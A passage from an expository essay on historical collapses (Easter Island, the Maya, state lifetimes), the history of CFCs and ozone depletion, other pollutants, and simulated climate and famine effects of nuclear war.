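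More recent work supports a role for climate. In Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025), Redmond Stein describes a drought that began around 1550 and lasted more than a century. His team measured hydrogen in the wax of ancient leaves and estimated that rainfall fell by 600 to 800 millimetres a year. At about the same time, the islanders built fewer ceremonial platforms and began to choose leaders through athletic contests instead of inheritance. Stein sees no strong evidence that the population crashed.

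Easter Island's population collapsed after Europeans arrived. Dutch sailors killed 10 to 12 islanders during the first landing in 1722, according to Marshall's *What really happened on Easter Island?* (2026). In the 1860s, Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population, and a smallpox outbreak then left only about 110 people alive. The islanders had destroyed much of their environment, but they are a poor example of a society that destroyed itself by doing so.

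### The Classic Maya

The Maya abandoned most of their cities in the southern lowlands, in and around what is now northern Guatemala, between about 750 and 950. A laser survey by Marcello Canuto and colleagues (2018) suggests that the central part of the lowlands had held 7 to 11 million people. Archaeologists agree that the collapse happened and disagree only about its causes. Roman lists soil degradation, drought, epidemics and class conflict among the proposed explanations.

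The evidence for drought is good. Nicholas Evans and colleagues (2018) analysed water trapped in crystals at the bottom of a lake in Yucatán and concluded that rainfall had dropped to about half of today's level, and to less than a third at the worst times. Daniel James and colleagues (2025) used a stalagmite to study individual seasons and found eight droughts between 871 and 1021 in which the rainy season failed for at least three years running. One lasted 13 years, too long for farmers who stored a year or two of maize to get through.

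Deforestation might have caused harm by eroding the soil or by reducing rainfall. The evidence for erosion does not fit the timing of the collapse. Flavio Anselmetti and colleagues (2007) found that soil washed into one Guatemalan lake fastest many centuries before the collapse, when far fewer people lived there. Cameron McNeil and colleagues (2010) found that forest around the city of Copán had been recovering during the centuries before its rulers fell. A climate simulation by Benjamin Cook and colleagues (2012) suggests that clearing the forest reduced rainfall by 5 to 15%. That would have made a drought worse, but it is far too small a reduction to explain a halving of rainfall.

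Politics affected when and where cities fell. In the Petexbatún region, war had brought down the city of Dos Pilas by 761, more than a century before the droughts in the stalagmite record. People there tore stone from their own palaces to build defensive walls. Chichén Itzá, in the drier north, grew into a great power as the southern cities emptied. Drought probably made the southern kingdoms much harder to sustain, and their wars and rivalries made it harder for them to cope. Damage the Maya did to their own environment may have contributed, but it is the least well supported of these causes. They had been clearing forest in the region for some two thousand years by the time of the collapse, so it did not come soon after they became able to damage their land.

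### How long states and civilisations last

Single cases can always mislead, so some researchers have studied the lifetimes of many societies at once. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, used a list of 87 farming civilisations that the Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp had compiled for the years 3000 BCE to 1000 CE. The shortest lasted 14 years and the longest 1,150. Harper found that the number still standing at age *t* roughly follows

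107 × exp(−0.0035*t*)

which means a constant risk of 0.35% a year, regardless of age. Harper states that half of such civilisations would end within 82 years, but at that rate it would take ln(2)/0.0035, or 198 years. This agrees with the median of around 200 years for premodern societies that *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* cites.

However, the risk may have been lower in a civilisation's first decades. Harper's curve starts at 107 civilisations, but the list has only 87, and the curve does not fall to 87 until an age of about 58 years. This would be expected if few civilisations ended that early. If so, their average lifetime would be about 344 years (58 plus 1/0.0035), close to the average of 336 that Kemp reported.

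In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues found the same pattern more clearly in a larger dataset of 324 premodern states from five millennia. A state's risk of ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for a very long time. States therefore age much less severely than people, whose risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Lindy's law would instead predict that a state's risk is highest at the start.

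The early rise suggests that something slowly weakens states. It could be worn-out soil, but it could equally be corruption, inequality or debt. Tim Kohler, a co-author of the study, thinks outside shocks are often only triggers, and that whether they bring down a society depends on what is happening inside it.

The lifetime of a state is also a poor measure of environmental ruin, because most states probably end when a neighbour conquers them. In the simulation in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, only 30% of states collapse from within, and growing rivals annex the rest. The farmers of a conquered state usually go on farming the same land under new rulers. The lifetimes of states therefore cannot be used as the lifetime of a technological civilisation, even though both are often a few hundred years.

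### Tainter on complexity and Kemp on elites

Running out of resources does not by itself explain why a society collapses. Roman points out that societies build administrations, allocate labour and invent things to cope with shortages. Scarcity therefore tends to make a society more complex at first.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, canals and laws, all of which take resources to maintain every year. They adopt the most effective and least demanding solutions first, so each further addition brings in less. Suppose, for illustration, that a society uses *C* units of food a year on its institutions and gains 10√*C* in return. Its surplus is largest when *C* is 25, at 25 units. Beyond that point each addition uses more food than it brings in, and when *C* reaches 100 nothing is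 left over. A drought that the society could once have survived from its reserves can then destroy it. For many of its people, returning to a simpler way of life may even save resources.

Tainter's main example is Rome, which had paid for its expansion with plunder. When the conquests stopped, the empire had to pay for the defence of its long borders out of each year's harvest. Emperors stretched their income by reducing the silver in the main coin, from nearly 100% to less than 5% in under three centuries. The theory explains why the same shock destroys one society and not another, but nobody has a good way to measure complexity or its returns. In a 2006 review of archaeological cases, Tainter found none that clearly showed a society collapsing because overpopulation or overconsumption had ruined its resources.

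Kemp puts more of the blame on rulers. *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers 5,000 years and more than 400 societies, and calls kingdoms and empires that rule by force "Goliaths". In Kemp's account, elites extract more and more wealth from people and land. This leads to infighting, poverty, environmental damage and bad decisions, until a war, a disease or a change in the climate destroys the weakened society. Kemp considers the present world a single global Goliath and told the Guardian that "self-termination is most likely", as Tangermann reports in *Expert Says Collapse of Human Civilization Looks Like the Most Likely Scenario*. Kemp thinks people could avoid this through more genuine democracy and by taxing the rich.

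Roman had already objected to theories of this kind on the grounds that greedy elites and class conflict exist throughout a society's history, so they cannot explain why it collapsed when it did. Almost every premodern state was unequal, and all of them ended, some after decades and others after a thousand years. To test Kemp's theory, researchers would have to compare the lifetimes of more and less equal states and check whether inequality grew before each collapse.

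The forecast of self-termination goes beyond the historical record, because no past collapse came near to ending humanity. It depends on what is new about the modern world, such as nuclear weapons and global warming. History may support Kemp's view that powerful people often ignore danger, but it gives no way to estimate the probability that ignoring it will be fatal this time.

### Regional collapses and a connected world

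Archaeologists disagree about whether "collapse" is the right word. Savage Minds' *Questioning Collapse* (2010) reviews a book of essays whose contributors prefer "resilience". They point out that the Maya and the Easter Islanders still exist, and that societies change constantly without ending at any clear moment. Diamond replied that it makes no sense to call a society "heart-warmingly resilient" if most of its people die. The disagreement is partly about what has to survive, since a people can outlast the loss of its cities, its government and most of its population.

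Many people survived collapses by moving. *Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* describes how famine emptied a region. At Cowboy Wash, the inhabitants abandoned their houses with most of their belongings inside. At Castle Rock Pueblo, attackers killed at least 40 people. Many survivors settled further south, where their descendants live today. Societies can also collapse without environmental trouble. The early medieval state of the Piast dynasty in Poland grew rich by selling slaves for silver, expanded for 50 to 70 years and then failed. *Unbalanced social–ecological acceleration led to state formation failure in early medieval Poland* rules out climate as a cause and points to a small population attempting large conquests.

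A connected world is safer in some ways. A country whose harvest fails can buy grain from another continent, which the Maya could not do. Satellites also measure forest loss from year to year, so people no longer have to rely on memory to notice it. But connections can also spread a failure. Suppose ten regions each face Harper's risk of 0.35% a year, which gives each about a 30% chance of failing within a century. The chance that all ten fail in the same century is about one in 200,000 if they fail independently, but about 30% if they always fail together. In practice, trade lowers the risk for each region but also makes regions more likely to fail together, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

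Kemp argues that a collapse today would be worse than earlier ones because few people could go back to growing their own food and rulers fighting to keep power would have nuclear weapons. The people who left the Southwest could walk to places with better rain. Moving helps much less when the damage is to the atmosphere, which every country shares.

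## Ozone-destroying chemicals and other industrial pollutants

Within sixty years of inventing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), people had thinned the ozone layer over Antarctica and much of the northern hemisphere. For most of that time, nobody knew it was happening. This is the clearest example of an industrial civilisation gaining the power to damage its whole planet, using it by accident, and then stopping.

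### A safe refrigerant

Household refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide, ammonia and methyl chloride, which could poison people or catch fire if they leaked. The head of research at General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley to find a better refrigerant. According to McLinden and Huber (2020), in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, Midgley and two colleagues looked for a stable, non-flammable, non-toxic substance that boiled between −40 and 0 °C. They ruled out the elements in the periodic table whose compounds were unsuitable, which left carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur, hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine. Commercial production of the first CFC refrigerant began in 1931. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents too.

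Judged by the dangers people knew about, CFCs made homes safer. But their stability also meant that nothing near the ground destroyed them. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, lists the usual ways in which the lower atmosphere gets rid of a gas. Visible sunlight breaks up coloured gases, rain washes out soluble ones, and most gases that contain hydrogen react with oxygen compounds in the air. None of this works on the main CFCs. They drift around for decades until they reach a height of 25 to 30 kilometres, above most of the ozone that had shielded them from the harshest ultraviolet light. There the light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms:

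Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up an oxygen atom that could have formed another one, and frees the chlorine to react again. A single chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before something removes it.

In the early 1970s people released about a million tons of CFCs a year. If each chlorine atom destroys 100,000 ozone molecules, the chlorine in one year's emissions could eventually destroy about thirty times as much ozone as the atmosphere contains. The ozone layer survives because sunlight keeps making new ozone from ordinary oxygen.

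### From detection to warning

James Lovelock had built a detector sensitive enough to find traces of CFCs in clean air. In 1971 he took it on a voyage from England to Antarctica and found the refrigerant CFC-11 in every sample. The atmosphere contained roughly as much of it as had ever been made. Lovelock wanted to use the gas to track how air moves. In their 1973 paper, he and his colleagues wrote that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard".

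The chemist Sherwood Rowland wondered what eventually happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the air. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which funded his work on radioactivity, let him use some of that money to find out. Mario Molina, a young researcher who had just joined his group, chose the problem from several options. Neither had much experience studying the atmosphere. In 1974 they reported that CFCs would break up in the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. They estimated that CFC-11 lasts 40 to 55 years in the air and CFC-12 lasts 75 to 150. Later measurements gave lifetimes of 50 and 102 years, respectively.

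The industry disputed the science. In 1975 the chemical company DuPont took out a full-page advertisement asking for more facts, and one of its senior officials called the science "pure science fiction", according to EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*. Many scientists were wary too. Almost no university chemistry department invited Rowland to speak for nearly a decade, the New Statesman (2012) reports, and Lovelock called for a "bit of British caution". Rowland added to the doubts in 1976 by announcing results that weakened the case against CFCs before checking them properly.

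The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them. Manufacturers switched to substitutes such as butane. Most other countries kept using CFC sprays, and Time reports that total CFC production kept growing. Forecasts of the damage rose and fell as chemists learned about more reactions. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* says that these changing forecasts helped people who wanted to stress the uncertainty, and that the US government took a "wait-and-see" approach to other uses of CFCs. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that continued production at 1977 levels would eventually destroy 5 to 7% of the world's ozone. The public lost interest. One manufacturer had identified possible replacement refrigerants as early as 1977.

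The delay allowed more CFC-11 to build up in the air. In the northern hemisphere, its concentration rose from about 70 parts per trillion in 1971 to 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. If the rise was steady during the 1970s, the concentration was about 110 when Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, so more than half of the CFC-11 in the air in 1987 was added after that.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

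In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over their station disappeared every spring. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. The October average was 300 to 320 units in the 1960s and below 200 in 1984.

Nobody had predicted this. Chemists expected chlorine to do most of its damage high in the stratosphere, where there is relatively little ozone. Lower down, most chlorine is tied up in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, that leave ozone alone. The Dutch chemist Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, lists five conditions that have to coincide before the hole can form:

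1. The winter air cools below about −80 °C, so that particles of nitric acid and ice form.
2. The two harmless compounds react with each other on these particles and produce chlorine gas.
3. The Sun returns in spring and splits the gas into chlorine atoms.
4. The atoms start a chain of reactions that destroys ozone without needing free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height.
5. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air, while more reactive chlorine sinks into it from above.

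In the fourth step, two molecules of ClO have to meet, so the speed of destruction is proportional to the square of the concentration of ClO. Chlorine in the stratosphere rose to about six times its natural level, which made this process about 36 times as fast. Damage of this kind is easy to miss early on, because when chlorine had only doubled, the process was still only four times as fast as a natural rate that was too small to matter.

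Researchers at first disagreed about whether CFCs or natural changes had caused the ozone hole. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the polar vortex from southern Chile. On 23 August it found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) but nearly normal ozone, because the Sun had only just returned. By 16 September two-thirds of the ozone was gone, and ozone was low exactly where ClO was high. Governments meeting in Canada adopted the Montreal Protocol that same day, so they agreed to control CFCs before they could have seen the best evidence.

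The original treaty only required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. But evidence of ozone loss soon grew, including over places where many people live. Earlier analyses had found no significant loss in the northern hemisphere. Rowland and his colleague Neil Harris examined each month separately in the records of a Swiss station that had measured ozone since 1931, and found that winter ozone had clearly fallen since 1970. An international panel then found winter losses at all 18 northern stations with long enough records. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 the industrial countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

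| Step | Year | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial production begins | 1931 | – |
| Lovelock finds CFC-11 from England to Antarctica | 1971 | 40 |
| Molina and Rowland publish their warning | 1974 | 3 |
| The United States bans CFC spray cans | 1978 | 4 |
| Farman's team reports the ozone hole | 1985 | 7 |
| Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 2 |
| Industrial countries' deadline for ending production | 1996 | 9 |

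People made CFCs for 43 years before they knew of the danger, and the industrial countries then took another 22 years to stop. That was long enough to do a great deal of harm, but only about half as long as the first period. A civilisation can therefore react fairly quickly to a warning and still do most of its damage before it knows of the danger.

### The world avoided

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals was uncontrolled and grew by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. By 2020 the simulated planet had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The ozone holes over the poles lasted all year. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone stayed constant until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. This happened because stronger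 upward movement of air had cooled the tropical stratosphere enough for the kind of chemistry that causes the Antarctic hole.

The global average for ozone was about 300 Dobson units before the damage, so a 67% loss would leave about 100. That is slightly less than the lowest value measured over the South Pole in 2026, which was 105. Scientists define the ozone hole as the area below 220 units.

The sudden collapse of tropical ozone is the most worrying result, because stopping production in the 2050s would have been far too late. CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of 102 years, so half of the amount in the air is still there after 71 years.

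The simulation is unrealistic as a forecast, however, because it assumes that people keep increasing production for decades while the ozone layer disappears. Savitch and colleagues made a similar assumption about their simulated civilisations, which could not cut emissions however hot their planet became. Four countries restricted CFC sprays before anyone had measured any ozone loss, so it is hard to believe that nobody would have acted after 17% of the layer had gone.

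A second simulation needs fewer assumptions because it covers years that have already happened. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* used the actual weather of the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2010–11. Satellites recorded a minimum of about 230 Dobson units that spring. In the simulation without the treaty, the minimum fell below 120, and the loss lasted for months instead of weeks. The Arctic would have had a deep ozone hole, much closer to large populations than the Antarctic one.

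Neither study shows that civilisation would have collapsed. In Newman and colleagues' simulation, sunburn-causing radiation at northern mid-latitudes more than doubled in summer by 2060. That would have caused many more skin cancers and eye diseases, and probably damaged crops and sea life. But a doubling would raise the ultraviolet index on a typical summer day in London from about 7 to about 14, and people in parts of the tropics already experience values that high. The simulation ends in 2065 with the ozone layer largely destroyed, so worse might have followed. Researchers would have to model harvests and ocean food chains under that radiation to judge whether civilisation would have collapsed.

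### If the refrigerant had contained bromine

Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued in his Nobel lecture that the world had come close to much worse ozone loss. In a 2002 essay in *Nature*, he wrote that if chlorine had behaved like bromine, the ozone hole would have been global and lasted all year by the mid-1970s, and that the world escaped this "more by luck than by wisdom". Bromine destroys ozone in the same way as chlorine but far more efficiently, partly because its compounds break up easily, so it does not need polar clouds to set it free. Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010) quotes Crutzen's figure that bromine is 45 times as effective as chlorine.

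A rough calculation supports his date. If each of the 70 molecules of CFC-11 per trillion that Lovelock found in 1971 had carried a single bromine atom in place of its chlorine, they would have had the effect of 70 × 45, or about 3,150, chlorine atoms per trillion. Crutzen puts the chlorine in the stratosphere at about 3,000 around the start of this century, when it was near its peak. So by the mid-1970s this one gas alone would have posed roughly the same threat to the ozone layer as the layer really faced a quarter of a century later.

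Chemists would have been much less prepared. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone described the chlorine reactions only in 1973, while studying exhaust from the planned space shuttle. People would have seen ozone levels fall worldwide without knowing why. They might have found the cause within a few years, since scientists took only about two years to explain the Antarctic hole. But some bromine compounds last at least as long in the air as CFC-11, so the damage would have continued for decades after a ban.

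It is less clear how close the world came to using bromine. Mother Jones describes the use of chlorine as a chance decision by DuPont, and The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us* also calls it a close call. Bromine was among Midgley's eight elements, and manufacturers later sold bromine compounds called halons for putting out fires. But Midgley's team had noticed that compounds tended to be less toxic the higher their elements stood in the periodic table, and bromine is below chlorine. Chlorine is also far cheaper, partly because seawater contains nearly 300 times as much of it. Manufacturers therefore had good reasons to prefer chlorine, but the choice was still lucky for the ozone layer because none of those reasons concerned ozone.

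### Luck and response

The book that contains Crutzen's account of the hole mentions other helpful circumstances. Scientists already knew some ozone chemistry from studying the likely effects of supersonic aircraft. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone for decades, so its researchers could recognise a trend. Very few people lived in the regions that lost the most ozone.

Luck mainly affected how much time people had to respond. In Newman and colleagues' simulation, tropical ozone began to collapse 79 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The industrial countries ended CFC production 22 years after the warning, well before the simulated collapse. If industry had used bromine instead of chlorine, heavy worldwide losses might have begun before the warning, and an equally quick response would have come too late to prevent them. People also deserve some credit for having enough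 time, because they had funded research and long-term measurements with no obvious use.

The response was slower than it needed to be. According to the Nobel Foundation, international negotiations had no real urgency until the hole appeared in 1985. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) note in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* that the threat by then had proved far worse than forecast. If the Antarctic winter had been a few degrees warmer, there would have been no dramatic hole to alarm anyone, and production of the chemicals might have grown for many more years, doing more harm to the rest of the world.

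Survivorship bias makes it risky to infer from this one escape that civilisations usually escape.

### The ozone layer in 2026

Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned chemicals. Those already in the air disappear so slowly that the size of the ozone hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization, or WMO (2026). At its worst, about 37 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak season, more than twice the size of the United States, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures it together with NASA.

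The cause was an unusually strong and large polar vortex. Weather systems that normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disrupt the vortex were weak in August and September, so the air stayed cold over a wider area. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimates that at the chemical levels of 2000 the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger. The decline in these chemicals had therefore reduced its area by about 12%. Weather can change the area by much more than that, so neither year is strong evidence of the long-term trend. The hole's tendency to form later in the season is better evidence, and Newman takes it as a sign of healing.

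The WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor a scientific assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the next assessment, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year. The new assessment also covers how ozone would respond to spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet.

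Part of the remaining danger comes from a treaty exemption that still lets factories use ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators allowed this because they believed that only 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found both assumptions wrong. Use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). By these figures, emissions are about nineteen times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% leaked.

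If the leaks continue, they will delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. That date probably refers to the return of the chemicals to their 1980 level, whereas the 2040 given above refers to ozone itself. The leaking gases also warm the planet, and by mid-century they would have the same effect as about 300 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*.

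Some producers have also broken the rules. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, although production should have ended. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell again. The treaty survived this violation because a network of stations could detect it. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that ten years of such production would have delayed the end of the ozone hole by a few years, and that lasting emissions of 67,000 tons a year would delay it by well over a decade.

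Spaceflight is a newer threat to the ozone layer. Stanley (2026) reports in *Rocket Launches and Reentries Harm Earth's Ozone Layer* that companies and governments plan to launch nearly 10,000 spacecraft in the coming years. Rocket exhaust and burning satellites release pollutants high in the atmosphere, and solid fuels appear to do the most harm. Like the refrigerant industry before it, the space industry was once so small that hardly anyone worried about it.

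### Lead, DDT, acid rain and PFAS

CFCs may be an unusually successful case of pollution control. The table compares them with four other well-known pollution problems. DDT is an insecticide, and PFAS are very long-lasting fluorine compounds used in products such as non-stick pans and firefighting foam.

| Pollutant | First large-scale use | First warning | Control | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
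| CFCs | 1931 | 1974 | US ban on sprays in 1978, worldwide treaty in 1987 | Ozone layer slowly recovering |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | Mid-1920s, from doctors | US limits from the mid-1970s, last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021 | Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel |
| DDT | Early 1940s | Mid-1940s, from wildlife biologists | US ban in 1972, worldwide treaty in force from 2004 | Treaty allows it only against insects that spread disease |
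| Acid rain | 19th century, from burning coal | 1850s in English cities, 1960s for Scandinavian lakes | European sulphur treaty in 1985, US law in 1990 | Much less in Europe and North America, falling in China |
| PFAS | Late 1940s | 1960s and 1970s inside companies, about 2000 in public | Worldwide limits on one compound from 2009 and on a few others since | Thousands of compounds remain legal |

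The delay from first warning to first major control was 4 years for CFCs, about 27 for DDT and about 50 for leaded petrol. For acid rain it was either less than 20 years or more than a century, depending on which warning is treated as the first. For PFAS it was about 9 years from the time the public knew, but more than 30 from the time some manufacturers had evidence of harm. These figures are too uncertain to show whether people are getting faster at responding, and the PFAS case gives little reason to think they are.

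Pollution controls have usually worked where countries applied them. Crutzen notes in *The "Anthropocene"* that damage from acid rain had eased in Scandinavia and north-eastern America after large cuts in sulphur emissions, while it was still getting worse in East Asia. China has since cut its sulphur emissions steeply. PFAS pollution is harder to undo because the chemicals barely break down. *F for Forever* reports that nearly every person on Earth now has measurable amounts of PFAS in their body, and that DuPont has paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle claims over their health effects.

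### What made control possible

Several things made CFCs easier to control than most pollutants. Substitutes were available, since butane worked well in spray cans and one of the main replacement refrigerants had appeared in a patent in 1959. A small number of large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments did not have to persuade millions of people to change their habits. DuPont, the largest producer, was also well placed to sell the replacements. Satellite maps of the ozone hole helped people picture the damage from an invisible gas.

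Leaded petrol shows that these advantages are not enough. A few companies made the additive, which Midgley had also invented, and alcohol could do the same job in engines. The harm was visible early, when five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924. Several cities and states briefly banned the fuel, yet it remained on sale in the United States for another seventy years. The deaths showed that large doses were dangerous, but it was much harder to see what small doses were doing to millions of children, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research. American regulators finally acted partly because lead ruins the new catalytic converters that cars needed to reduce smog.

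The comparison also bears on Thorstad's objection that each country would rather let others pay for global safety. That would lead us to expect countries to clean up local pollution first, but the United States restricted CFC sprays, which harm people everywhere, only four years after the warning, and left lead in its own citizens' air for half a century. Cost probably explains much of this. CFCs were cheap to replace, and American officials estimated in the 1980s that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if no other country acted. Thorstad's problem arises only when acting alone costs a country more than it gains, so the Montreal Protocol does not show that countries can solve it. Cutting carbon emissions is a much harder test for most countries.

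The substitutes for CFCs also caused problems. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators, don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them as well. Some of the chemicals replacing hydrofluorocarbons break down into a very persistent acid that many regulators class as a PFAS. Chemists now check for more kinds of harm than Midgley did, but they can still miss kinds they don't know about.

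All five cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. A pollutant becomes famous when it does serious harm and somebody discovers that harm. The table therefore omits problems that companies fixed quietly at an early stage, so societies look slower to respond than they are. Because it also omits harms that nobody has noticed yet, it overstates how alert societies are. A fairer test would trace what happened to every chemical that factories made in large amounts in, say, 1950. This would be difficult to do for today's products. In 2020 Zhanyun Wang and colleagues counted more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures registered for production and use, and companies keep the identities of over 50,000 of them secret.

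## Nuclear weapons and the climate

A large nuclear war could darken and cool the planet within weeks, and within a few years it could destroy more of the ozone layer than refrigerants did over decades. This makes nuclear weapons the clearest example of a technology that could quickly damage the whole environment.

Leaders who use nuclear weapons could damage the climate without intending to, or even knowing that they would. By 1960 the United States alone had more than 18,000 warheads. Its planners expected blast, fire and fallout, but nobody had worked out what the smoke would do. In 1982 Crutzen and the chemist John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would burn forests and fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke. A year later Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues calculated that burning cities would produce even more smoke, enough to keep temperatures below freezing in summer.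 They called this "nuclear winter". Soviet scientists reached the same conclusion that year with a three-dimensional climate model (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*). If these calculations were right, then for more than twenty years the superpowers could have caused a worldwide famine without knowing that they could.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

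The flash from a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires in the rubble of wrecked buildings. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, describes how separate fires can merge into a firestorm if there is enough fuel and the weather is right. A powerful column of hot air then carries the smoke upwards.

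How long the soot in this smoke stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere above has no rain, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight can also carry soot higher, because the dark particles absorb it and heat the air around them, which then rises and takes them with it.

The soot absorbs sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground, so the land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, and crops fail from cold, darkness and drought.

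The soot also heats the stratosphere, which speeds up the destruction of ozone. *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War Results in Enhanced Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2021) simulated a global war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the air. The simulated planet lost up to 75% of its ozone, compared with 67% by 2065 in the simulation of uncontrolled CFC production. The soot shielded the ground from ultraviolet light at first, but as it cleared, the ultraviolet index in the tropics stayed above 35 for four years, about three times what people there are used to. A simulated regional war with 5 million tonnes of soot destroyed 25% of the ozone, which took 12 years to recover. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues found in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (2026) that a small war in the tropics could do more harm to the ozone layer than a large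 one further north.

### Famine in six simulated wars

The best-known estimate of the death toll comes from a 2022 study led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University, which Robock and colleagues summarise. Xia's team used a climate model to simulate the weather after six hypothetical wars, then fed the results into models of crops and fisheries. Five of the wars are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth is between the United States, Russia and their allies, with attacks on China as well.

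| Warheads on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Food calories in the second year, compared with 2010 | Direct deaths (millions) | Famine deaths by the end of the second year (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | +14% | 27 | 255 |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | −6% | 52 | 926 |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | −17% | 97 | 1,426 |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | −28% | 127 | 2,081 |
| 500 | 100 | 47 | −37% | 164 | 2,512 |
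| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | −77% | 360 | 5,341 |

Average temperatures over farmland fell by up to 1.5 °C in the smallest simulated war and 14.8 °C in the largest. During the last ice age, the planet as a whole was about 5 °C colder than now.

The famine figures are based on four assumptions: people eat all stored food in the first year, countries stop trading food, half of the grain that now feeds animals goes to people instead, and each country keeps as many of its people alive as it can while the rest get nothing. The calculation uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, so the largest war would starve four people in five.

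In the smallest war, the world would have more food for people than in 2010, because they would eat animal feed. The 255 million deaths therefore depend on the assumption that trade stops. The team calculates that if trade stopped without any war and farmers kept feeding grain to animals, about 5% of the world's people, or some 350 million, would not have enough food. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, everyone could survive if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. The largest war would leave far too little food, however people shared it.

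A real war may also be smaller than the largest one in the table, which assumes 4,400 warheads used on cities, more than are now deployed worldwide. The largest scenario that the National Academies propose for future research has 2,000 warheads, aimed at a mixture of targets, and they consider it likely that a country would use only about half its arsenal. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 warheads on cities would produce about 68 million tonnes, which is still between the last two rows of the table.

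### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Xia's figures start from soot that is already high in the atmosphere. A team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubts that most of the soot would rise that high.

*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) simulated a war between India and Pakistan with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs, including the fireballs and the fires. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. The cooling was slight and lasted no more than five years. With 5 million tonnes of soot placed between 9 and 13 kilometres up instead, the paper's climate model gave roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about fires and smoke, and much less about what soot does once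 it is high up.

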